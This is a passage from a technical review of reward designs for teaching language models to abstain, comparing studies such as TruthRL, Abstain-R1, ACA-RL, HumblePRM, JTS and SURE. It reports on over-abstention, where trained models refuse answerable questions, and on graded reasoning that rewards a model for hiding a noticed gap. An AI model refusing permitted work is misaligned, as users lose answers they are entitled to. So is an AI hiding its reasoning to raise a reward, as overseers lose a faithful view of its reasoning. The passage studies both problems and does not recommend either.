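| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 |

Both reasoning models abstained much more than the ordinary models of similar accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, likewise says that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. The questions may explain part of the difference from AbstentionBench. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so a model has to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, while most of AbstentionBench's questions are flawed or have no agreed answer. Reasoning could make a model better at abstaining on the first kind of question but worse on the second.

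That can't explain why two of the studies got such different results on the unanswerable problems in UMWP. Song and colleagues' models declined at most 8% of them after training. The five reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested declined between 31% and 82%, with the two Qwen3 models at 80% and 82%. Liu and colleagues' prompt was more forceful, since it ruled out extra assumptions and asked for a reason. Their models had also been through a developer's full training process, while Song and colleagues tested theirs right after a training run on maths problems alone.

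Results also differ on whether larger models abstain more. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often. In Liu and colleagues' tests on SUM, the 14-billion-parameter model in each of two Qwen-based families abstained more often than the smaller one, at 37% versus 21% in one family and 54% versus 47% in the other. Each of those two comparisons covers only one pair of small models.

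Later training can also offset what an outcome reward teaches. Ravikumar acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made their models better at abstaining through training aimed at honesty, without waiting for benchmarks to change. But Ravikumar conjectures that this training helps mainly when a model detects its own uncertainty, not when it is confidently wrong, and says this still needs testing.

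Kalai and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

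## Can an outcome reward be changed so that it teaches abstention?

A right-or-wrong reward favours guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Developers can use a ternary reward to change this without grading any reasoning steps. It gives 1 for a right answer, *a* for abstaining and −*w* for a wrong answer.

### When answering beats abstaining

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. On average, answering earns

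p · 1 − (1 − p) · w = p(1 + w) − w

Abstaining earns a, so answering is better only if

p > (a + w) / (1 + w)

If w and a are both 0, as in the usual RLVR reward, the threshold is 0 and the model should always answer. If the model loses a point for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining (w = 1, a = 0), it should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With w = 3 and a = 0, the threshold rises to 75%.

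Penalizing wrong answers doesn't help if abstentions get the same penalty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else has w = 1 and a = −1, so the threshold is 0 again.

A developer can also let the user choose the threshold. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Jiayun Wu and colleagues in which the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. With w = 1, the formula gives a threshold of t.

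The formula describes the best behavior for a model that knows p. The reward doesn't include p, so the model still has to learn to recognize the questions it usually gets wrong.

### TruthRL's third reward value

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, a binary reward would give both the same score, but the ternary reward gives them 0 and −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1.

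In a larger group, an abstention gets a positive advantage if wrong answers outnumber right ones, and a negative advantage if the reverse is true. The earlier example was a policy that abstains half the time and otherwise guesses with a 10% chance of success. Its abstentions get an advantage of −0.23 under a binary reward. Under the ternary reward, they get +0.69, and its guesses average −0.69.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and provided up to 50 retrieved web pages for each question. Another language model judged the answers. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

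| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |

The ternary reward halved the wrong answers compared with the binary reward, and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. If the binary-trained model had abstained on a random 24% of questions, its accuracy would have dropped by about 14 points. The ternary-trained model was therefore fairly good at choosing when to abstain. On a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-trained model answered nearly all of them wrong.

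Accuracy fell more on other benchmarks. Averaged over CRAG and three others, the ternary reward reduced wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8% and right answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model should abstain when it can only guess.

### How much abstaining should earn

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the one-point penalty for a wrong answer. The thresholds below come from the formula.

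| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But their truthfulness score uses the same values as that reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the score gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining would score higher than the model trained with 0, at about 52 against 49. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

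Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% should make a model withhold answers that are 50% to 75% likely to be right. Between the last two rows, abstentions rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1, so about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right. Between the first two rows, that share was 13%, below the 25% to 50% that the formula predicts. The rows come from separate training runs, so the match is only rough.

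Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried a similar range of rewards on two smaller models. They used multiple-choice medical questions and again deducted one point for each wrong answer. The test set had only about 100 questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
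| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Each question had four possible answers, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. With a threshold of 25%, neither model abstained.

A reward that makes one model usefully cautious can stop a weaker one from answering at all. With a threshold of 65%, Granite, which had answered 47% of questions correctly before training, abstained on every question. If a model with that accuracy can't tell which of its answers are right, it earns the most reward by never answering. Qwen had answered 67.5% correctly, just above the threshold, and kept answering most questions.

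The reward also has no effect if the model never abstains during training, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training and not at all after reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues then tried first training it on example answers, 30% of which were randomly replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. They describe this as a loss of about 10 points of accuracy compared with the untrained model, but accuracy was 31 points lower than the 66% reached with reinforcement learning alone.

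### A strict verifier can stop a model from answering

Wei and colleagues also replaced the language model judge with a rule-based verifier during training. The resulting model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right.

The threshold formula suggests a likely cause. A rule-based verifier that compares wording will reject some right answers because the model phrased them differently. If it accepts only half of the right answers, a model that is right 90% of the time earns rewards as if it were right 45% of the time. That is below the 50% threshold, so abstaining earns more on every question. Under a binary reward, the same verifier would weaken the training signal but wouldn't make abstaining more rewarding than answering.

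### Preference pairs against online training

A developer can also teach abstention with DPO by training the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and marked the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was right. For those questions, they paired "I don't know" with a wrong answer, and for the rest they paired a right answer with a wrong one. In iterative DPO, they rebuilt the pairs after each round of training.

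| Training | Average truthfulness on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | −16.4 |
| DPO | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −0.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.0 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 25.6 |

They conclude that it is better to learn online, from responses the current policy has just written. Iterative DPO's improvement over its first three rounds supports this, but its decline in the fourth shows that rebuilding the preference pairs isn't always enough.

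But the two methods also teach the model to decline different questions. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 responses is right. The DPO method then treats the answer as known and never makes abstention the preferred response. The ternary reward favours abstaining on any question the model would get right less than half the time. A fairer test would build the DPO pairs with the same 50% threshold.

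Fixed labels hurt the ternary reward too. When Wei and colleagues gave a full point for abstaining on questions marked as outside the model's knowledge, the ternary reward's truthfulness score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They think the score dropped because the labels stayed the same while the model's knowledge changed during training.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method, TIAR, estimates difficulty from the group of responses that GRPO has already sampled:

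p̂ = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

TIAR then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. Suppose a group contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The ternary reward gives each abstention an advantage of 0.30. Since p̂ is 1/3, TIAR adds 0.33, for a total of 0.63.

Pan and colleagues add this term after GRPO has calculated the advantages. When they changed the abstention reward itself, the group's average reward also changed, which reduced the advantage of right answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

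TIAR leaves the threshold at 50%. The ternary reward already gives abstentions a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones. TIAR's extra term is positive in exactly the same cases, so it strengthens the push towards or away from abstaining without changing its direction.

TIAR's measured gains over the plain ternary reward were small. Pan and colleagues compared the two on AbstentionBench, using an F1 score that combines the share of necessary abstentions a model makes with the share of its abstentions that are justified. TIAR scored higher on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was almost unchanged. The researchers trained each version only once. A version with 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than either the full adjustment or none, which suggests that differences between runs may be as large as TIAR's effect.

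### Two values can be enough

A reward with only two values can teach abstention if abstaining gets the higher one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a response a reward of 0 if it contradicts retrieved web pages and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" doesn't contradict them, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer.

With a = 1 and w = 0, abstaining earns as much as a correct answer and the threshold is 100%, so this reward alone gives an uncertain model no reason to answer. The KL penalty does give it a reason, because it keeps the policy close to the original model. Under the formula for the best policy in RLHF, responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and answers wrongly the other 75%. As training removes the wrong answers, correct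 answers and abstentions stay in a ratio of four to one, so they approach 80% and 20%.

In practice, a model can't make this adjustment perfectly for every question. On two sets of short factual questions, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6% on average. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was mostly unchanged, so the training had preserved its knowledge and made it less likely to answer when unsure. They also stopped training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

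### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach has the model always answer but also state its confidence c, between 0 and 1. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that Wei and colleagues summarize, uses this reward:

r = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer stated with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

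If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. That reward rises with p, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is likely to be wrong and stating low confidence in it.

As Wei and colleagues point out, even a perfectly calibrated model will give wrong answers if it always answers, but an application can hide answers below a chosen confidence level. It can also change that level later, while a ternary reward fixes the threshold during training. However, a user can't tell from a low confidence score whether the model lacks a fact or the question lacks a detail.

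### Teaching a model to spot unanswerable questions

These rewards teach a model about its own limits, because whether answering or abstaining earns more reward on average depends on how often the model gets a given question right. The CRAG questions used to train TruthRL and TIAR all had answers. To teach a model to recognize unanswerable questions, developers usually add some to the training data.

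Song and colleagues restored refusals in three of their four models by replacing a tenth of the maths training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by removing, blurring or contradicting information in the originals. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged 87% of the changes correct. The reward was still binary, but a model now earned 1 for a right answer to an intact problem or for "I don't know" on an altered one.

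Suppose a model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve an intact version with probability p. Abstaining earns an average reward of u, and answering earns (1 − u)p. When u is 0, the model should guess, however unlikely it is to be right. This reward therefore teaches the model to detect unanswerable problems, but not to abstain just because a problem is too hard for it. Difficulty affects the choice only when u is above 0. If u is 20%, for example, the model should abstain when p is 10% but answer when p is 90%.

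With this change, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, compared with 8% after ordinary training. The model that improved least, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, declined only 4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware, although it had trained only on maths. That score doesn't show whether it would also decline factual questions it could answer. Song and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal. The three Qwen models' accuracy was unchanged on MATH-500 but fell by 7 to 10 points on AMC23, a small benchmark.

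### Giving credit for naming what is missing

"I don't know" doesn't help a user fix a faulty question. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, therefore reward a model for explaining what is missing. Apart from a point for correct formatting, their reward is:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
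| "I don't know", without the right explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference. For the notebook problem without the pen's price, trace F would earn the full point because it says that the price is missing.

Abstaining on an answerable question scores worse than giving a wrong answer. The reward therefore discourages the model from abstaining when it doesn't know the answer, and teaches it to decline only when the question is faulty.

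Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on example responses, then applied this reward. On their test set, the model went from declining 9.4% of unanswerable questions to declining 68.1%, and it correctly explained the problem in 55.1%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, declined 52.2%. The examples contributed a lot to the result. The model correctly explained the problem in 37.0% of cases when trained on the examples alone, and in 8.5% when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

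They describe the effect on answerable questions as modest because the finished model wrongly declined 20.4% of them, compared with 18.8% before training. But a version trained without unanswerable questions wrongly declined only 0.5% and answered 67.5% correctly, ten points more than the finished model. Removing the penalty for unnecessary abstention raised the share of answerable questions wrongly declined to 36.2%.

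### Asking for the missing detail

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, divide responses to questions with missing details into five types. Applied to the notebook problem without the pen's price, their method, ACA-RL, would give these rewards:

| Response | Type | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks what the pen costs | Asking | 1.0 |
| Answers (11 − x) / 3, where x is the pen's price | Conditional answer | 0.6 |
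| F: notes that the price is missing and declines | Abstention | 0.3 |
| E: notes that the price is missing, assumes 2 euros and answers 3 | Stated assumption | −0.3 |
| D: answers 11/3 without comment | Unsupported answer | −1.0 |

Although each response gets only one score, this reward separates D from E, which a key reading "cannot be determined" treats as equally wrong.

About 30% of the training problems had a missing or altered detail. Qwen3-8B first learned to abstain, then gradually replaced some abstentions with questions and conditional answers. On a benchmark of 274 such problems, it scored 51.7. A version trained with a reward like Song and colleagues' scored 48.7, and one trained only on ordinary problems scored 8.7. The benchmark favours ACA-RL because it uses the same five categories as the training reward. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent scoring.

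ACA-RL also lowered accuracy on ordinary maths problems less than rewarding "I don't know" alone did. Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% on GSM8K with ACA-RL, 88.0% with the "I don't know" reward, and 93.9% when trained only on ordinary problems. When a model suspects that something is missing from a problem, asking a question or giving a formula is a useful alternative to refusing.

### The cost in over-abstention

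The share of unanswerable problems in training affects how much ordinary ability a model loses. Tong and colleagues tested three shares in shorter training runs:

| Problems with a missing detail | Score on those problems | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1 | 52.6 |

The training method can matter even more. Wei and colleagues also trained a model to imitate "I don't know" on CRAG questions outside its knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of math problems unlike those training questions, this model abstained 91.3% of the time. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved slightly more of them than it had before training.

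*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests whether models tuned for abstention do better than other models or only make a different trade-off. Its benchmark contains 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, and the models could consult a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. That copy covers 700 of the questions. The other 300 concern features documented later, so their answers are missing from the copy and probably from the models' training data.

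Thakur and colleagues tested Abstain-R1 and two sizes of another tuned model, Trust-Align. All three declined more of the 300 questions that the wiki couldn't answer than the models they were built from, but they also attempted fewer of the 700 that it could. The 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align model correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B, which wasn't one of the abstention-tuned models, correctly declined 83.3% and attempted 95.7%.

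Thakur and colleagues compared the tuned models' abstention rates with the best rate that the other models reached at the same willingness to answer. The tuned models matched or came close to that rate but didn't exceed it. This is a demanding standard for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, because some of the others were much larger. The test also didn't include TruthRL or TIAR, and Abstain-R1 had learned to spot faulty questions rather than gaps in its knowledge.

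The result fits the threshold formula. Raising the reward for abstaining makes a model decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. To give fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones, a model has to get better at telling which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

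## What can step labels teach about abstention that outcomes cannot?

An outcome reward can give a model credit for declining to answer, but it scores different failures the same. When the notebook problem omits the pen's price, trace D reaches 11/3 with no sign that anything is missing, while trace E points out the omission, assumes a price and reaches 3. If the answer key is "cannot be determined", both traces score 0, although they need different corrections.

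Step labels can record that difference. Suppose a policy writes traces D, E and F, and in F it notes that the price is missing and declines to answer. A grader marks three parts of each trace: its account of what the question supplies, its judgment of whether that account supports a definite answer, and its final response. D's account is wrong, but a definite answer follows from it, so its labels are 0, 1, 0. E gets 1, 0, 0 and F gets 1, 1, 1. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the reward covers only the final response, and when each part's label is compared with the labels for the same part of the other traces.

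| Trace | Final response only: every token | Step labels: account | Step labels: judgment | Step labels: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| E | −0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| F | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The outcome reward makes E's accurate remark less likely, whereas the step labels make it more likely and penalize the decision to answer most heavily.

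Over many responses, the outcome reward does better than this example suggests, because F contains the same remark as E. Suppose the policy notices the gap half the time, declines in 30% of those cases, and otherwise always answers. The rewards then have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.36, so responses with the remark get an average advantage of 0.42 and those without it get −0.42. Outcomes can therefore teach a model to notice gaps and act on them, if it already sometimes declines. If every response in a group resembles D or E, the outcomes give GRPO no training signal, while step labels would still reward E's remark.

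### A test that changes only the labels

HumblePRM, the reward model for questions about images, uses nearly the same three labels. Reddy and colleagues call an image ambiguous if it supports at least two plausible readings, one of them unsafe, and nothing visible shows which is right. For example, a pile of unmarked capsules could be supplements or illegal drugs, so a model shouldn't confidently explain how to store them.

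The PRM and the ORM trained on the same 3,000 traces, half of which concerned ambiguous images. The PRM learned from labels on the description, the judgment and the response, while the ORM learned only from the response label. Each reward model then guided the GRPO training of a small policy, Qwen 3.5 2B, on 2,500 image-question pairs.

The main test used 931 pairs that three leading models had all classified as ambiguous. A response passed only if it declined because of the ambiguity, so confident refusals and confident answers both failed. Another 1,200 questions tested the policies on clear images. Reddy and colleagues then repeated the policy training with Gemma 4 E4B, a larger model from a different family, using the same two reward models.

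| Policy | Reward model | Clear images: right (%) | Ambiguous images: declined for that reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 47.42 | 48.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | ORM | 54.67 | 48.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | PRM | 54.08 | 61.55 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.08 | 58.97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | ORM | 62.58 | 55.42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | PRM | 63.17 | 63.59 |

The two reward models helped about equally on clear images. On ambiguous ones, the PRM raised Qwen's score by 13 points and the ORM left it unchanged. Gemma gained less than 5 points with the PRM and lost more than 3 with the ORM. With 931 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points. Qwen's gain is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions, while Gemma's is borderline. The standard error doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Reddy and colleagues report only one run per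 condition.

One test item paired a photograph of a warehouse full of cardboard boxes with a request to recommend a financial product supposedly shown in it. The ORM-trained policy refused on the grounds that financial advice is clearly unsafe. The PRM-trained policy declined because the boxes had no labels to identify the product. A user can respond to the second reply by sending a better picture. Reddy and colleagues chose their examples for clarity, but even in these, the PRM-trained policy didn't always cite missing information. When a user asked how to compile a profile of a person, its final reply cited concerns about surveillance and didn't mention any ambiguity in the image.

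### What the comparison leaves open

The ORM's labels did credit abstention, since a trace that correctly declined to answer about an ambiguous image received a positive final label. A second set of scores suggests that training on these labels taught the policy a good deal about abstaining. For this analysis, the judge sorted responses into those that helped because the scene looked safe, those that abstained because it was ambiguous, and those that failed to answer for some other reason.

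| Policy | Reward model | Abstained on ambiguous images (%) | Abstained on clear, safe images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 21.8 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | ORM | 72.5 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | PRM | 91.1 | 4.84 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 12.1 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | ORM | 28.5 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | PRM | 38.8 | 1.76 |

By this measure, the ORM alone gave Qwen 51 of the 69 points it gained with the PRM. For both model families, the PRM still did better on ambiguous images. It also caused less than half as much over-abstention as the ORM with Qwen, but slightly more with Gemma.

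The ORM did nothing for Qwen under one rubric and a great deal under the other, possibly because of how the scores were calculated. For each model, the shares that helped and abstained add up to 100%, so the calculation apparently leaves out responses in the third category. Suppose a model abstains on 20 ambiguous images and helps with 80, for a rate of 20%. If training turns 70 of the helpful answers into confident refusals, 20 abstentions and 10 helpful answers remain, and the rate rises to 67% even though the number of abstentions hasn't changed. The ORM-trained policy's reply about the warehouse was a confident refusal. This could explain the discrepancy, but Reddy and colleagues don't report how many responses fell into the third category. The wording of the rubric also matters, since the untrained Qwen model scored 48.66% under one and 21.8% under the other.

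No humans checked these scores or the ambiguity labels. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the three models that selected the ambiguous images.

Reddy and colleagues say that the PRM returns one verdict per step, but they don't say whether GRPO gives each step its own advantage. If they added the verdicts together, GRPO could no longer distinguish D from E. D, E and F would total 1, 1 and 3, which GRPO would normalize to the same advantages as the ORM's 0, 0 and 1. The PRM's benefit would then have to come from traces with other combinations of errors, or from the PRM giving more accurate verdicts because it learned from three labels per trace instead of one. So the experiment is good evidence that the extra labels produced a better reward model, and weaker evidence that crediting individual steps helped the policy.

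### Grading the judgment inside a single score

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models behave like E. For each question with missing information, a language model judged whether the tested model noticed the problem in its trace and whether it abstained in its final answer. Human annotators checked 300 responses for each of these two tasks and agreed with the judge about 96% of the time.

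Their training method, Judge-Then-Solve (JTS), makes the model assess the question before trying to solve it. The model lists what the question supplies, checks whether anything is missing, and concludes either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it concludes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline. The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples and then trains with GRPO. Its reward has three main parts:

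- one point for following the format;
- one point if the final response is consistent with the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right;
- one point for a right answer or a justified abstention, and minus one for declining an answerable question.

The last part applies only if the response earned the other two points. A length adjustment of at most 0.1 also favours shorter responses when the model should have declined but didn't.

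Gu and colleagues compared JTS with an outcome reward that used only the last part. They also tried a version with example responses and the length adjustment but no separate judgment.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: noticed / declined (%) | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: noticed / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 / 18.6 | 52.9 / 21.1 |
| Outcome reward | 64.7 / 52.7 | 69.4 / 63.6 |
| Examples and length adjustment, no judgment | 67.9 / 61.1 | 78.0 / 69.2 |
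| JTS | 88.7 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 72.4 |

Before training, both models declined in only about 40% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. The outcome reward raised this to 81% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger, without grading any step. This fits the earlier calculation, in which outcome rewards reinforce both noticing and declining. JTS raised both figures above 99%, partly because its format requires the model to stop as soon as it concludes "unanswerable".

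Compared with the version that lacked the separate judgment, JTS raised the share of flawed questions declined by 27 points with the 14-billion-parameter model but by only 3 points with the 30-billion-parameter one. The separate judgment also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the smaller model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the larger. Gu and colleagues trained each version once.

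SURE, the method from Tsvilodub and colleagues, penalizes reasoning that continues after the model has noticed a gap. On questions that they should decline, the untrained models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and then kept going. The reward is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 · (1 if the final response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 · (n − k) / n

where n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A justified abstention counts as right. If the judge finds no such sentence, the last term is 0.

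Suppose F mentions the missing price in its fourth sentence and stops there, while E mentions it in its fourth sentence and then writes six more. D never mentions it. For JTS, suppose that D concludes "answerable" and E concludes "unanswerable" before giving a number. Without the small length adjustment, the rewards are:

| Trace | JTS | SURE |
|---|---|---|
| D: misses the gap and answers | 2 | 0.5 |
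| E: notices the gap and answers | 1 | 0.2 |
| F: notices the gap and declines | 3 | 1.0 |

Both rewards score E below D. Declining is still the best option, but a model that answers anyway scores higher if it leaves out the remark about the missing price. When a model's reasoning is graded, the same pressure can stop that reasoning from reflecting what the model does. Crediting each step separately would avoid this, because E's remark would receive its own positive advantage, but JTS and SURE give the whole response a single score.

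JTS made both models mention what was missing more often, so the results don't suggest that they learned to hide it. SURE could also reward a model for mentioning it later, since a larger k reduces the penalty, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that k stayed about the same or fell.

SURE's clearest benefit was shorter reasoning, by 44% on average. It also improved abstention over the untrained models, but so did a plain outcome reward that gave credit for justified abstention. On maths problems with a value removed, the outcome reward did better with two of four models, SURE did better with one, and the fourth was nearly tied. On AbstentionBench, averaged over three models with about 4 billion parameters, the outcome reward led to more abstention, while SURE kept more accuracy on answerable questions:

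| Reward | Declined, subjective or false-premise questions (%) | Declined, other flawed questions (%) | Accuracy on the answerable questions in each group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 69 | 64 / 72 |
| Outcome only | 73 | 85 | 56 / 69 |
| SURE | 61 | 77 | 66 / 72 |

### Rewarding good reasoning about a fact

Wei and colleagues also tested whether TruthRL's ternary reward, under which abstaining earns 0, would work better with an added reward for reasoning. A language model read the reasoning and gave it a score q of 1 if it provided precise information for answering the question correctly, and 0 otherwise. They combined q with the outcome reward r in three ways:

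| Final reward | Truthfulness | Wrong answers (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 37.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| r · (1 + q) | 37.0 | 19.4 | 54.7 |
| r + 0.5q | 36.1 | 19.1 | 59.1 |
| r · q for right answers, otherwise r | 35.6 | 19.3 | 55.1 |

None of the combinations improved truthfulness, but the differences are too small to safely conclude that they harmed it. The outcome reward alone raised the reasoning score from 50.2% to 56.6%, and only the additive version raised it further.

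This counts against the idea that grading reasoning will automatically make a model more truthful, but it is a weak test of step labels. The judge gave one score to the whole reasoning and looked for information that would answer the question. Reasoning that correctly concludes that the documents don't contain the answer has no such information. In an analysis of the untrained model, none of the responses that abstained got credit for their reasoning. Two of the formulas also leave an abstention's reward at 0 whatever q is. A fairer test would have the judge assess whether the evidence supported a definite answer, which is what HumblePRM's label on the judgment records.

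### Withholding answers without step labels

A system can also abstain without changing how the model reasons. In selective prediction, a reward model scores the solutions, and the system withholds an answer if its score is too low. Uesato and colleagues tested this on grade-school maths in 2022. When they let the system abstain on 30% of the questions, the error rate among the questions it answered fell from 12.7% to 2.7%. For every 100 questions, the system withheld about 11 wrong answers and 19 right ones. Their best system used an outcome reward model (ORM), so it didn't need step labels to identify most of its errors.

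That system has to finish a solution before rejecting it. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model stop at any token in exchange for a fixed reward a. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and everything written so far. The rule is to stop as soon as

V < a

This is the threshold for a ternary reward with no penalty for wrong answers, applied at every token instead of once. Suppose a is 0.5. If a solution to the original notebook problem opens with 11 − 2 = 9 and has a 90% chance of succeeding from there, the model continues. If it opens with 11 + 2 = 13 and has a 10% chance, the model stops.

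Davidov and colleagues prove that if V is known exactly, this rule's average reward is never lower than that of always finishing, because the rule stops the model only when the expected reward from continuing is below a. It also never does worse than using V to decide once, before the model writes anything. A single decision at a fixed later point can beat it, because a solution that looks hopeless early may recover.

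To estimate V, the share of solutions that succeed from a given point, they collected complete solutions, checked the final answers, and labeled every token in a solution right or wrong to match its final answer. They then trained a small network to predict that label from the language model's internal activations. A good opening in a failed solution is labeled wrong, but the prediction that best fits many such labels is V.

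On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3-mini normally got 16% right. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the answers it did give were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which normally got 43% right, the figures were 91% and 75%. Withholding 90% of answers is an extreme setting, and it means Phi-3-mini gives right answers to about 6 problems in 100 instead of 16. The probes also transferred between datasets. One trained on grade-school problems worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself.

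Other methods based on internal activations have performed worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with Liu and colleagues' probe, which stops the reasoning once it predicts that a question is unanswerable. With Qwen3-4B, the probe correctly declined 79.2% of the unanswerable questions, no more than the untrained model, and wrongly declined 33.3% of the answerable ones. The SURE-trained model correctly declined 83.4% and wrongly declined 18.4%.

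Like a low confidence score, a low V doesn't show whether the question lacks a detail or is too hard for the model. In maths, Davidov and colleagues tested the method only on problems with known answers, so their results don't show how V behaves when a question has none.

### Monte Carlo labels can reward guessing

Labeling steps doesn't by itself give abstention any value. This follows from how Monte Carlo labels work, although none of these experiments tests it directly. Suppose a question has a known answer and the model writes "I don't know, so I won't answer". The continuations sampled from that step will decline to answer, so none will match the answer key and the step will get a label of 0.

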